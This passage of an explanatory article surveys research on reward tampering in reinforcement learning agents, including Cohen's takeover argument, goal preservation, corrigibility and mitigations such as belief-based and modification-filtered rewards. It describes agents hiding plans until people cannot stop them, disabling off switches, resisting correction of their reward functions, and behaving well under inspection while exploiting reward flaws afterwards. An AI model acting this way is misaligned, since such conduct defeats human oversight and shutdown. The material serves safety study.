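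3. The agent doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical machinery of reward.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and it is cheap according to both of them.
5. If people cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

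The first four assumptions imply that the agent would test whether it can control its reward channel and learn that it can. The last two imply that it could seize the channel and keep it even if people resisted.

A simple calculation shows why the third and fourth assumptions matter. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step from honest work and has n steps left. It can spend one step on the test with the paper, earning nothing on that step. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent leaves the paper in place and earns 1 on each of the remaining n − 1 steps. If the hypothesis is false, it goes back to earning 0.5. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis. The test costs 0.5 and has an expected gain of 0.5p(n − 1), so it is worthwhile if

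p > 1/(n − 1)

With 1,001 steps left, the agent should run the test if it thinks the camera hypothesis has more than a one in a thousand chance of being true, but with two steps left it never should. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore test even a hypothesis it considers very unlikely, unless its starting assumptions nearly rule that hypothesis out.

### Objections to the assumptions

The most fundamental objection is to the first assumption. Some critics, with whom Cohen argued on Twitter, deny that an agent has to try to maximise reward to earn a lot of it. A chess program that tries to win at chess will collect the rewards for winning without taking their source into account.

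Cohen accepts this for chess but not for agents that must learn new tasks quickly. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. He argues that to do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to test ideas about what produces reward. His critics replied that people come to a new game with expectations about what counts as success, and then revise them. Cohen answers that if reward is the measure of success, looking for the cause of success is the same as looking for the cause of reward. He adds that an agent that has found testing such ideas effective in new games would consider doing it elsewhere too.

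This doesn't settle the dispute. A player can use the score to learn the rules of a game without caring about a score that somebody has edited by hand, and in ordinary play that player behaves just like one who wants the highest number by any means. The critics also point out that people mostly don't pursue dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system, at all costs. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for instance, begins before any experience could have rewarded it, so evolution must have built in some human goals directly. If he is right, human behaviour is weak evidence about a system whose goals come only from reward, whichever side cites it.

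This objection doesn't apply to an ideal planner that maximises reward by definition. Everitt and colleagues also argue that because people can easily see how tampering would raise an agent's reward, there is no principled reason an advanced system built to maximise reward couldn't see it too.

The other assumptions are open to more specific objections, and Cohen concedes some of them. In the essay, he gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how likely each assumption is to fail for various shares of the extremely advanced agents that people might build without trying to avoid his argument. He considers the second assumption the most likely to fail widely, with a 40 per cent chance that it fails for at least 40 per cent of such agents. It may fail for an agent whose designers keep its behaviour close to an imitation of a human, since such an agent won't run every experiment worth running.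 Cohen expects developers to rely less on this restraint once their systems generally outperform people.

The third assumption probably fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. The hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell that records the result. An agent that adopts the simpler hypothesis is like the office robot whose model contained no cable. Cohen argues that economically useful agents will usually need a model of the real world, and that an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses about its reward without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable hypotheses and perform worse as a result. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of advanced agents.

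The fourth assumption fails if the agent cares only about the near future, as in the two-step example, or if it knows that it will never see another reward. In the second case, the agent tries to maximise the reward it would have received, but no experiment can distinguish the two hypotheses because they would then predict the same future observations. Cohen admits that his original paper should have stated separately that the experiment is possible. The agent's best option is to satisfy both hypotheses at once. In the example, it would put the paper in front of the camera and guard it, and also devote vast resources to improving the universe. Several designs that limit what an agent can learn about its goal use this exception.

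Cohen had earlier proposed avoiding the fifth assumption by sealing an agent and its human operator in a room together until an episode of the task was over. The agent would care only about rewards within that episode, and tripwires would end the episode if anything threatened the seal. He thinks this could allow a theoretical argument that the agent cannot interfere with its reward, but he doubts that many developers would accept the inconvenience. He concedes very little on the sixth assumption, but he limits it to agents capable of taking over the world and says he doesn't expect a system with only human-level ability to pose this danger by itself.

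Cohen's overall estimate is at most a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by such people would violate at least one assumption. This is a personal judgement, and the argument is much less secure for real systems than for the ideal agent. A designer can escape the conclusion by breaking any one of the six assumptions, but Cohen argues that every designer would have to do so.

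### Idleness or defence

After the agent in Aslanides's maze had forced its reward signal to the maximum, it had no reason to prefer one action to another. Some people expect a powerful reward maximiser to end up the same way. They think it would break into its own computer, set its reward as high as possible and then do nothing, so it would be useless but harmless.

An agent could lose any reason to act if it overwrote the part of itself that compares plans. If its estimate of future reward were constant, no plan would look better than another. But a reward maximiser would judge this edit before making it, by the rewards it expects to receive. A permanently high estimate wouldn't stop an engineer from restoring the old program or switching off the machine. The agent would therefore overwrite its planner only if it valued the estimate itself or expected no interference.

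If the agent's planner still works, even a small risk of losing the signal gives the agent a reason to act. Suppose it receives 1 on every step until people switch it off, with a 1 per cent chance of that after each step. Without discounting, it can expect a total of 100. If it reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, it can expect 1,000. Guarding the signal doesn't reduce its reward, since the signal is at its maximum whatever the agent does, and the agent no longer needs to spend time on honest work. The agent in the maze was idle because the maze contained no threats to its signal.

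An agent can defend its reward signal without attacking openly. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before using the delusion box, and that it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If force is likely to provoke a response the agent can't withstand, its best defence may be to stay quiet and keep working. If a failed attempt to take control means permanent shutdown, an agent that earns 0.9 per step from honest work needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of succeeding, by the same arithmetic as for the box. Even then, it may wait for better odds.

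Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to wait in this way and hide its plans until people can no longer stop it. It might also create a second program to secure the reward channel for it. Switching off the original agent wouldn't then end the danger, because the second program would keep guarding the channel, even if the agent's computer was no longer running. Cohen also describes a way to detect such plans. If designers never give a reward above 0.9, an agent that predicts rewards of 1 must expect to take control of the channel. But if the designers also train the agent to avoid setting off this alarm, it will plan to give itself as much reward as it can without setting the alarm off.

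The most alarming version of the defence view concerns competition for resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. The reasoning is that the agent can never be completely certain its signal is safe, so it can always use more energy to make the signal slightly safer. Besides a preference for an intact channel, this requires that further protection keep reducing the risk, however slightly, and that gathering the resources not create more risk than it removes. The agent must also look far enough ahead, because one that cares about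 only the next ten steps gains nothing from a defence that takes twenty steps to build.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also argue that reward tampering combined with self-preservation is, if feasible, the optimal strategy for maximising reward. They argue that an AI that controlled its reward mechanism would have an incentive to preserve itself and acquire power and resources, so that it kept receiving the maximum rewards. They propose building AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

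For this claim about optimality they cite the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, which isn't independent support because Cohen is an author of both. The claim is also about the best available strategy, which a learning algorithm may never find. The words "if feasible" assume most of what the fifth and sixth assumptions are meant to establish, namely that the agent could take the channel from people and keep it. If it could, and if it planned far ahead, the defence view is more convincing for an ideal reward maximiser, because the value of a forced signal depends on the agent's chance of keeping it.

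## Would an agent want its reward function changed?

An agent with access to the program that computes its reward could force the output up, but it could also replace the program or let someone else replace it. It would then need a way to judge the change, and it normally judges things by the same reward function that is being changed. If an engineer edits the office robot's program to count emptied bins instead of mopped floors, a future full of emptied bins and dirty floors scores 0 by the old function and very highly by the new one. Neither function determines which of the two the robot should use, so the designers make that choice, perhaps without noticing, when they write the formula the robot uses to compare its options.

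### Three ways to score a rewrite

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function returns the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces that utility function with one that always returns 1.

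In the formal model, every action has two parts: a move in the world, and the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that leaves itself alone simply chooses its present function again. As usual, the value of an action is the utility of the next step plus the discounted value of everything after it. This leaves open which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to choose its later moves. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that fill these gaps differently:

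- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′, π_now)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_now)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_next)]

Here h′ is the history after the current action and the environment's response, u_now is the current utility function, and u_next is the one the agent installs. The current policy is π_now, and π_next is the policy that the change will produce. The term V values later steps in the same way, so the ignorant and realistic versions keep using u_now, while the hedonistic version scores each step with whichever function the agent has installed by then.

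Some invented numbers for the chess agent show how much this matters. With γ = 0.9, a steady 1 per step is worth 10. Honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, which is worth 5. After the rewrite, every move scores 1, so the agent has no reason to play well. Its careless play earns only 0.1 per step by the original function, which is worth 1. Suppose the agent can send the command along with an ordinary move.

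| Agent | What scores the future | Expected later play | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function installed by then | As now | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present function | As now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present function | Careless after a rewrite | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its reward function because it counts the 1s that the new function will return. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess whichever function it installs, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent leaves its function alone because it predicts that rewriting it would lead to one last good move followed by careless play, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 by its present function.

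### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, any policy that always installs the utility function that returns 1 is optimal, whatever else the agent does. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the rewrite reaches that limit in every possible future. The agent's behaviour can therefore become arbitrarily bad by its original utility function. The agent may then care only about surviving to keep receiving its new scores, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open which conditions lead to which result.

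The theorem about the ignorant agent shows that two policies have the same value if they make the same moves but install different things at some step. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not. The danger is that it could damage itself by accident. A Mars rover with this value function might drive into a rock that wrecks its computer, because it forecasts the future as if the same policy would still be in charge after the crash.

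If the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose moves that are optimal by the original utility function. Suppose the agent instead adopted a policy that would act worse than the old one after some possible reply from the environment. The new policy can't beat an optimal policy after any of the other replies, so the agent would have scored higher on average by keeping the old one. This contradicts the assumption that it was choosing optimally.

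This guarantee doesn't require a utility function that penalises self-modification. That is useful because a blanket penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so the agent may adopt a policy that would act terribly in situations that never arise.

The theorem depends on a condition called modification independence. The environment's responses must depend on the agent's actions, not its code, and the utility function must not depend on modifications either. This rules out a trading partner who inspects the agent's code and pays it to install a different goal. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real learning system would have to find out. In one respect the model is a stricter test than reality would be, because it lets the agent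 make any modification at any time.

Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem also doesn't exclude tampering with the reward signal. The chess agent's utility function returns the last reward received. A realistic agent will keep that function, but it may still alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move, which gives it high utility under the same function. An agent whose goal is a high reward signal can therefore preserve that goal and still wirehead.

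### Goal preservation before the theorems

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, according to the 2021 reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can change all of its own code, provided it first proves that each change is worthwhile. The program can even rewrite its utility function, but because its current utility function is among the axioms it uses in its proofs, it must first prove that the rewrite is useful according to that function.

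Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued for a much broader claim, without formalising it, that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their systems for measuring utility from corruption. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, summarises the argument with the example of a chess player whose goal is to play good chess. The player should resist a change to that goal if it would lead to playing less chess.

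Omohundro allowed for exceptions. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist having checkers added to its utility function. It also describes a very poor system that might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that would accept a partial change of goals to avoid being destroyed. The same calculation produces both the rule and the exceptions. Suppose the chess robot plays ten games a day and the new function would make it split its time equally between chess and checkers. It would then play five fewer games of chess a day, so it refuses the change. If its owner will scrap it for refusing, it can play either five games of chess a day or none, so it accepts. Its preference for its present function is instrumental, like the office robot's preference for a working cable.

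Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proof. He had designed agents that avoid the delusion box because their utility depends on a learned model of the world, and he wanted to know whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function and use the box after all. He proved that it would not, under three assumptions:

- The agent discounts the future at a constant rate.
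- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its program only for a strict improvement.

Hibbard's result depends heavily on the last assumption, that ties go to the existing program. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, whereas theirs covers every optimal policy. They add that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates every rewrite as equal to its existing program, so the tie-breaking rule is enough to keep it stable. Without the rule, it may modify itself at any moment, while the realistic agent still makes only harmless changes. Hibbard also warns that a physical agent may make mistakes, or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

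### Judging the future by the present reward function

To get protection for the reward channel out of this argument, designers have to change what the agent ranks futures by. The 2021 paper does so with the notation introduced earlier, in which the signal at step t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the content of the reward function at that moment. An agent at step k has at least two totals it could maximise:

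- Standard reward maximiser: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t
- Current-reward-function agent: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t

The reward maximiser and the current-reward-function agent differ only in the subscript on Θ. Like the hedonistic agent, the reward maximiser scores each future state with whatever reward program is running when it gets there. The current-reward-function agent scores simulated futures with its present program, so editing the program to return 100 adds nothing to a plan's score.

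The edit can still matter indirectly, because at the next step the agent will consult the new program and may behave differently. A robot that is first rewarded for rocks and later for diamonds might spend an hour pushing rocks into place and then push them all out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI), and they distinguish current-reward-function agents by how they deal with it. A TI-considering agent predicts that later changes to its reward function will change its behaviour, and plans accordingly. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will keep following its current function even if the program changes.

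A causal influence diagram shows the consequences. For the TI-considering agent, there is a chain

action now → later reward function → later action → later state → reward by the present function

so it may have a reason to control its later reward function. For the TI-ignoring agent the chain is broken, because its plan assumes that the later function has no effect on the later action. It therefore has no instrumental reason to influence the function at all, either to change it or to protect it.

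To show that a TI-considering agent would only want to preserve its function, Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions, which together amount to the modification independence of the 2016 paper:

- The reward function is private. It affects the rest of the world only through what the agent does.
- It is uninformative. Knowing what the function is, or will be, doesn't help to predict how the world will respond to an action.
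- It is state-based. The reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function is installed then.

Each of these conditions can fail in practice. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a changed function would reveal something useful about the world, a TI-considering agent may tamper with the function to see that reaction. A reward function that included a bonus for being replaced would give the agent a direct reason to seek replacement. The result for TI-ignoring agents requires only privacy and the state-based condition, because these agents plan as if they would never observe their later reward functions.

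An agent that wants to preserve its reward function would still not object to a new one if every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. For example, it would let an engineer double all the rewards.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a small gridworld where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward per step for each rock and each diamond in that area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles flip the numbers when the agent steps on them. Tampering here means going round the user to avoid the correction, or visiting the tiles that flip the numbers.

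A simplified version with one rock and one diamond shows how each agent reasons. Walking takes no time in this version, and an object in the goal area counts for ten steps. The first three columns of numbers give the value each agent assigns to a plan by its own formula, with a starting reward of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The last column gives the intended reward for what the agent then does.

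| Agent | Pass the user | Leave the function alone | Set both numbers to +1 | What it delivers | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | 10 | 10 | 20 | Rock and diamond | 0 |
| TI-considering | −10 | 10 | 0 | Rock | −10 |
| TI-ignoring | 10 | 10 | 10 | Diamond, once corrected | 10 |

The reward maximiser sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. The TI-considering agent foresees that if it passes the user, it will later deliver a diamond, which its present function scores at −1 per step. It therefore avoids the user and the number tiles and delivers the rock. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver the rock whichever way it goes, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Once the user corrects the function, the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

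Everitt and colleagues report the same behaviour for the optimal agents in the full gridworld. In the simplified version, the agent that protects its reward function does worse by the designers' standard than the one that tampers with it. The ranking would be different if the initial function had been right. The TI-ignoring agent's success also depends on the layout, because it neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out. If the shortest route to the rock bypassed the user, the agent would deliver the rock and never receive the correction. If the route crossed a number tile, the agent would scramble its own reward function.

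### The price of a protected function

The gridworld shows why goal preservation both reassures and worries safety researchers. The same calculation that stops a realistic agent from installing a worthless goal also makes it resist designers who try to correct a wrongly specified initial reward function. Everitt and colleagues list this problem under corrigibility, the field's term for an agent's openness to correction.

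They give two related examples, utility learning and exploration. Some designers want an agent to learn its utility function over time. If learning replaces one function with the next, a realistic agent will judge the later functions by its current one and will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. Designers also often make an agent try random actions occasionally, so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Since random actions usually lower the utility it expects, a realistic agent may remove the code that produces them.

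A standard reward maximiser is hard to correct because it will accept a new reward function that gives it more reward and resist one that gives it less. Closing a loophole usually reduces the reward it can get, so it will usually resist that correction.

A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction, but its indifference also has drawbacks. The 2016 paper treats indifference to self-modification as a fault that leads to accidental damage, while the 2021 paper treats a very similar indifference as a way of letting users stay in control. Both are right about the agents they describe. An agent that doesn't stop the user from editing its reward function also won't stop a software fault or a careless footstep from changing it. It won't prepare for an update that it knows is coming, either, so it may do work that it will undo after the update. According to the 2021 paper, the choice between the two designs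 depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

An agent can be aware of a change to its reward function and still ignore it. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still use the ignorant value function. A designer might therefore give a well-informed agent an objective that ignores such changes. Other methods try to make an agent want to learn from its user's corrections rather than merely tolerate them. These methods treat reward or feedback as evidence about the agent's goal, and they raise problems of their own.

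### Which learning algorithms ignore interference?

The agents discussed so far are ideal planners, whose designers choose the value function directly. Designers of a learning algorithm implicitly make a similar choice when they pick the rule for updating its estimates. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this choice for a related kind of interference, in which something changes the agent's actions but not its reward function. For example, a supervisor might stop a robot mid-task, or a damaged motor might turn a step left into a step right.

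They compared four algorithms. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

reward + γ × (the highest estimate for any next action)

Sarsa, another common algorithm, uses the estimate for one particular next action instead of the highest estimate. This rule is ambiguous when something can interfere with actions, so it has two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. The fourth algorithm was an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours the best, judged only by the total reward each one earns.

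Suppose a robot is about to enter a corridor. If it walks through, it will earn a reward of 10, but half the time a supervisor stops it there and it earns nothing. With γ at 0.9, Q-learning values entering the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it assumes that the robot will get to take the best next action. Empirical Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because it averages over what happens, including the interruptions. Now suppose the robot can disable the supervisor's off switch first, by taking a detour that reduces the value of the trip to 7. A robot using Q-learning would still prefer to walk straight into the corridor, while one using Empirical Sarsa would prefer to disable the switch, since 7 is less than 9 but more than 4.5.

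Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interfered. The proof assumes that the algorithms keep a separate estimate for each action in each state and try every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't.

In experiments, the algorithms behaved as the theory predicts. One gridworld had an off switch that the agent could disable. In another, the agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal, which brought a small reward but made many of its later moves random. A third task tested what happens when a supervisor inspects the agent's policy. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. The reward for honest completion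 is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 higher in each case. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the job and the agent receives a reward of −3. In one run out of ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Choice in the supervised task | Average reward there |
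|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Reality, exploits in both places | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Reality, exploits in both places | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulation, exploits in both places | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Reality, exploits only there | 2.7 |

Given the task's rewards, an agent that chose reality and always completed the job honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly try to exploit the real task and get caught. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference with its later actions but not with its current one, so it learns to stay where there is no supervisor. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found policies that behave well under inspection and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring algorithms may be the most desirable here, because they make the flaw in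 the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

No tested algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. The same trade-off separates TI-ignoring from TI-considering agents, since an algorithm that ignores interference by a supervisor also ignores the effects of drink. Designers can sometimes get both results by choosing what to count as interference. If the algorithm records the move the drunken agent intended, the random stumbling becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

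The algorithms behave differently because their update rules make different assumptions about the next action. Earlier researchers had guessed that the difference depended on whether an algorithm was on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

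Based on this work, the 2021 reward-tampering paper suggests that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. But Q-learning can still learn to tamper with its rewards, because it ignores interference with its actions but learns from whatever rewards arrive. If stepping on a tile raises all later rewards and the agent can see that the tile has changed, ordinary Q-learning will learn to step on it.

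### Filtering experience by present values

More recent work builds a current-reward-function test into practical learning algorithms. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, treat each new piece of experience as a proposed change to the agent. Their method wraps around a standard learner, either a neural-network version of Q-learning called DDQN or an algorithm for continuous movements called TD3. It keeps a learned model of the reward alongside the learner's estimates of long-run value. When a reward arrives that differs noticeably from what the reward model predicts, the method goes through these steps:

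1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs the two resulting policies forward from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with the agent's present reward model and value estimates, which it holds fixed for the comparison.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other.

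The method evaluates how the agent would behave after learning from the surprising reward, using the values the agent holds beforehand. It is similar to the realistic value function in this respect.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how accurate the scores are. If each score is within ε of the policy's true return under the intended reward, the difference between two scores can be wrong by at most 2ε. The method will therefore reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and will never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. When the method can simulate the environment exactly, ε is at most

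((1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

where n is the number of steps it simulates, ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q is the largest error in the value estimates. With γ at 0.9, ε_R at 0.05 and ε_Q at 1, simulating ten steps gives an ε of about 0.67, so the method is sure to catch any loss above 1.35. These are guarantees about intended reward, and nothing in the mathematics ensures that the errors are small. If the reward model has already learned the wrong thing, ε is large and the guarantee is empty.

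The tests covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In the tested version of rocks and diamonds, the reward function starts out correct, at +1 per step for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. Ordinary DDQN exploited the flaw. The filtered version kept gathering diamonds and did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. The results were similar in the other tasks, including one in which a robot arm could press a hidden button for a bonus of 50.

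Opryshko and colleagues also tested the agent without the filter, freezing the reward model after its initial training. The agent matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit came from having a good reward model and keeping it fixed. The filter mattered where the frozen model contained errors. In one gridworld, removing the filter led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in true performance.

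Another variant compared the policy before and after each single update, but it did not reliably prevent hacking because a single update hardly changes the policy. By the time the behaviour shifts, the value estimates and the reward model already favour the hack. An agent that checks its values only against their most recent version can drift a long way without ever failing the check.

The method also needs initial training on experience free of hacks. Without it, the method did no better than the ordinary learner, although in one gridworld 300 steps of this training were enough for every run to succeed. In a task with a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato, the method worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. The method doesn't help with specification gaming if the reward model has already learned the flawed reward.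 In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a learner circled to collect boosts instead of following the track, and the filter wouldn't reject this. In the robot tasks, the extra computation made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated initial estimates can entrench bad preferences. The 2021 version of rocks and diamonds would be a hard case for their method, because the initial function wrongly rewards rocks and the user's correction is the unexpected change. A copy of the agent that learned from the corrected rewards would gather diamonds and score badly under the old estimates, so the filter would probably discard the correction.

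## Can an agent treat reward as evidence about its goal?

Designers can try to build an agent that uses its reward signal as evidence about what it should be doing, rather than treating the signal as its goal. The difference is like that between a patient who wants to recover, who has no use for a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees, and a patient paid for every normal reading, who would be glad of one. An agent that treated reward as evidence would want an accurate reward channel if it understood that a falsified signal is poor evidence, but much of the difficulty is in ensuring that it understands this.

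*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick to contrast two kinds of agent. A machine offers you the most pleasant delusions possible but makes you useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, while an agent whose utility function ranks states of the world would refuse. However, somebody has to write that utility function, which is hard if the goal is something like making people happy. Rewards are much easier to provide, because the designers only have to respond to what they see. An agent that learned its utility function from rewards might refuse the machine without anyone having to write the function by hand.

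### Scoring the agent's model of the world

False input is a problem even if the designers know exactly what they want. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey described observation-utility maximisers, agents that apply a fixed utility function to their entire history of actions and observations. Such a function can penalise exploiting the bug, just as it could penalise the office robot for covering its lens. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can always ensure that input tampering brings no extra reward. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. But a designer who knew the right policy in such detail could program it directly.

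Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent should first infer a model of the world from its history and then compute utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness from that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

Hibbard's simplest formal example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. Since r always takes the value that s had one step earlier, an agent that observes the world guesses correctly every time. The variable s follows a fixed rule 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value. The agent can also replace its observations with values it chooses. If it does this for one step, it has to predict the value of s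 that it missed, so the expected utility of its next guess falls from 1 to 0.99. The longer it does this, the closer its expected utility per guess gets to 0.5, the same as guessing at random. Hibbard proves that the agent will not alter its observations.

This agent has an instrumental preference for true input, because true input improves its guesses. In a completely predictable world, the preference disappears once the agent has an accurate model, since it would learn nothing new from further observations.

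The designers must write the utility function before the agent has learnt its model, so they can refer to things in the model only by description. In the example, the description is "the variable that is not observed". If no variable fits it, or several do, the design fails. A more realistic agent might have to find "John Smith" in its model, and then his health. Hibbard accepts that the approach needs such assumptions about the world, and he supports it with examples instead of a general proof.

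In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues call rewards of this kind belief-based. The reward function uses the agent's belief state, an internal summary of what the agent has learnt, instead of its latest observation. To illustrate input tampering, they use a gridworld in which the agent sees only four tiles and receives a reward for each diamond it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. A reward maximiser fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. With a suitable belief-based reward function, the fake diamonds earn it no reward, because its beliefs still track where the real diamonds are.

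The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents 90 per cent confidence that a diamond has reached the goal as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have an incentive to protect its predictive model from updates, much as some current-reward-function agents protect their reward function. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its model will stay the same. But if the reward function misinterprets certain beliefs, the agent can still gain by coming to hold them.

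### Learning the goal from experience

Hibbard's agent knows its goal and has to learn about the world. Dewey also described value learners, which are uncertain about the goal itself. A value learner gives each candidate utility function a probability that depends on its history. It rates an action by

Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

where the outer sum runs over possible future histories h and the inner sum over utility functions u. The agent therefore judges each future by what it would believe about its goal in that future.

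The essay *value learners and wireheading* shows why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which before delivering. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged every future by its present beliefs, delivering to either place would be worth 0.5, and checking first would reduce this to 0.4. Under Dewey's formula, checking first is worth 0.9 because the drone will then know where to deliver, so it has a reason to want informative input.

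The same formula can give an agent a reason to tamper. The essay describes a value learner that flags pictures of the digit nine and receives updates to its utility function from people. Suppose it also had a magic button that could rewrite those people's brains. If pressing the button had positive expected utility, perhaps because the rewritten people would supply goals that were easier to satisfy, the design would be unsafe. One remedy is for the agent to predict future updates with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The agent then expects no gain from pressing the button, but it has to plan with a model that is wrong about its influence.

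The essay also points out that the formula is less flexible than it looks. The designers fix the rule P(u | h) in advance, so the inner sum is itself a function of the history:

U(h) = Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a complicated utility function. Whether it presses the button depends on the probabilities the designers wrote into the rule.

An agent that approximates a value learner may resist changes that a full value learner would accept. For example, a value learner that plans only ten steps ahead cares about its goals as they will stand at the tenth step. At the next step, it will look ahead to the eleventh, so it would like to modify itself to look only nine steps ahead.

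### Value reinforcement learning

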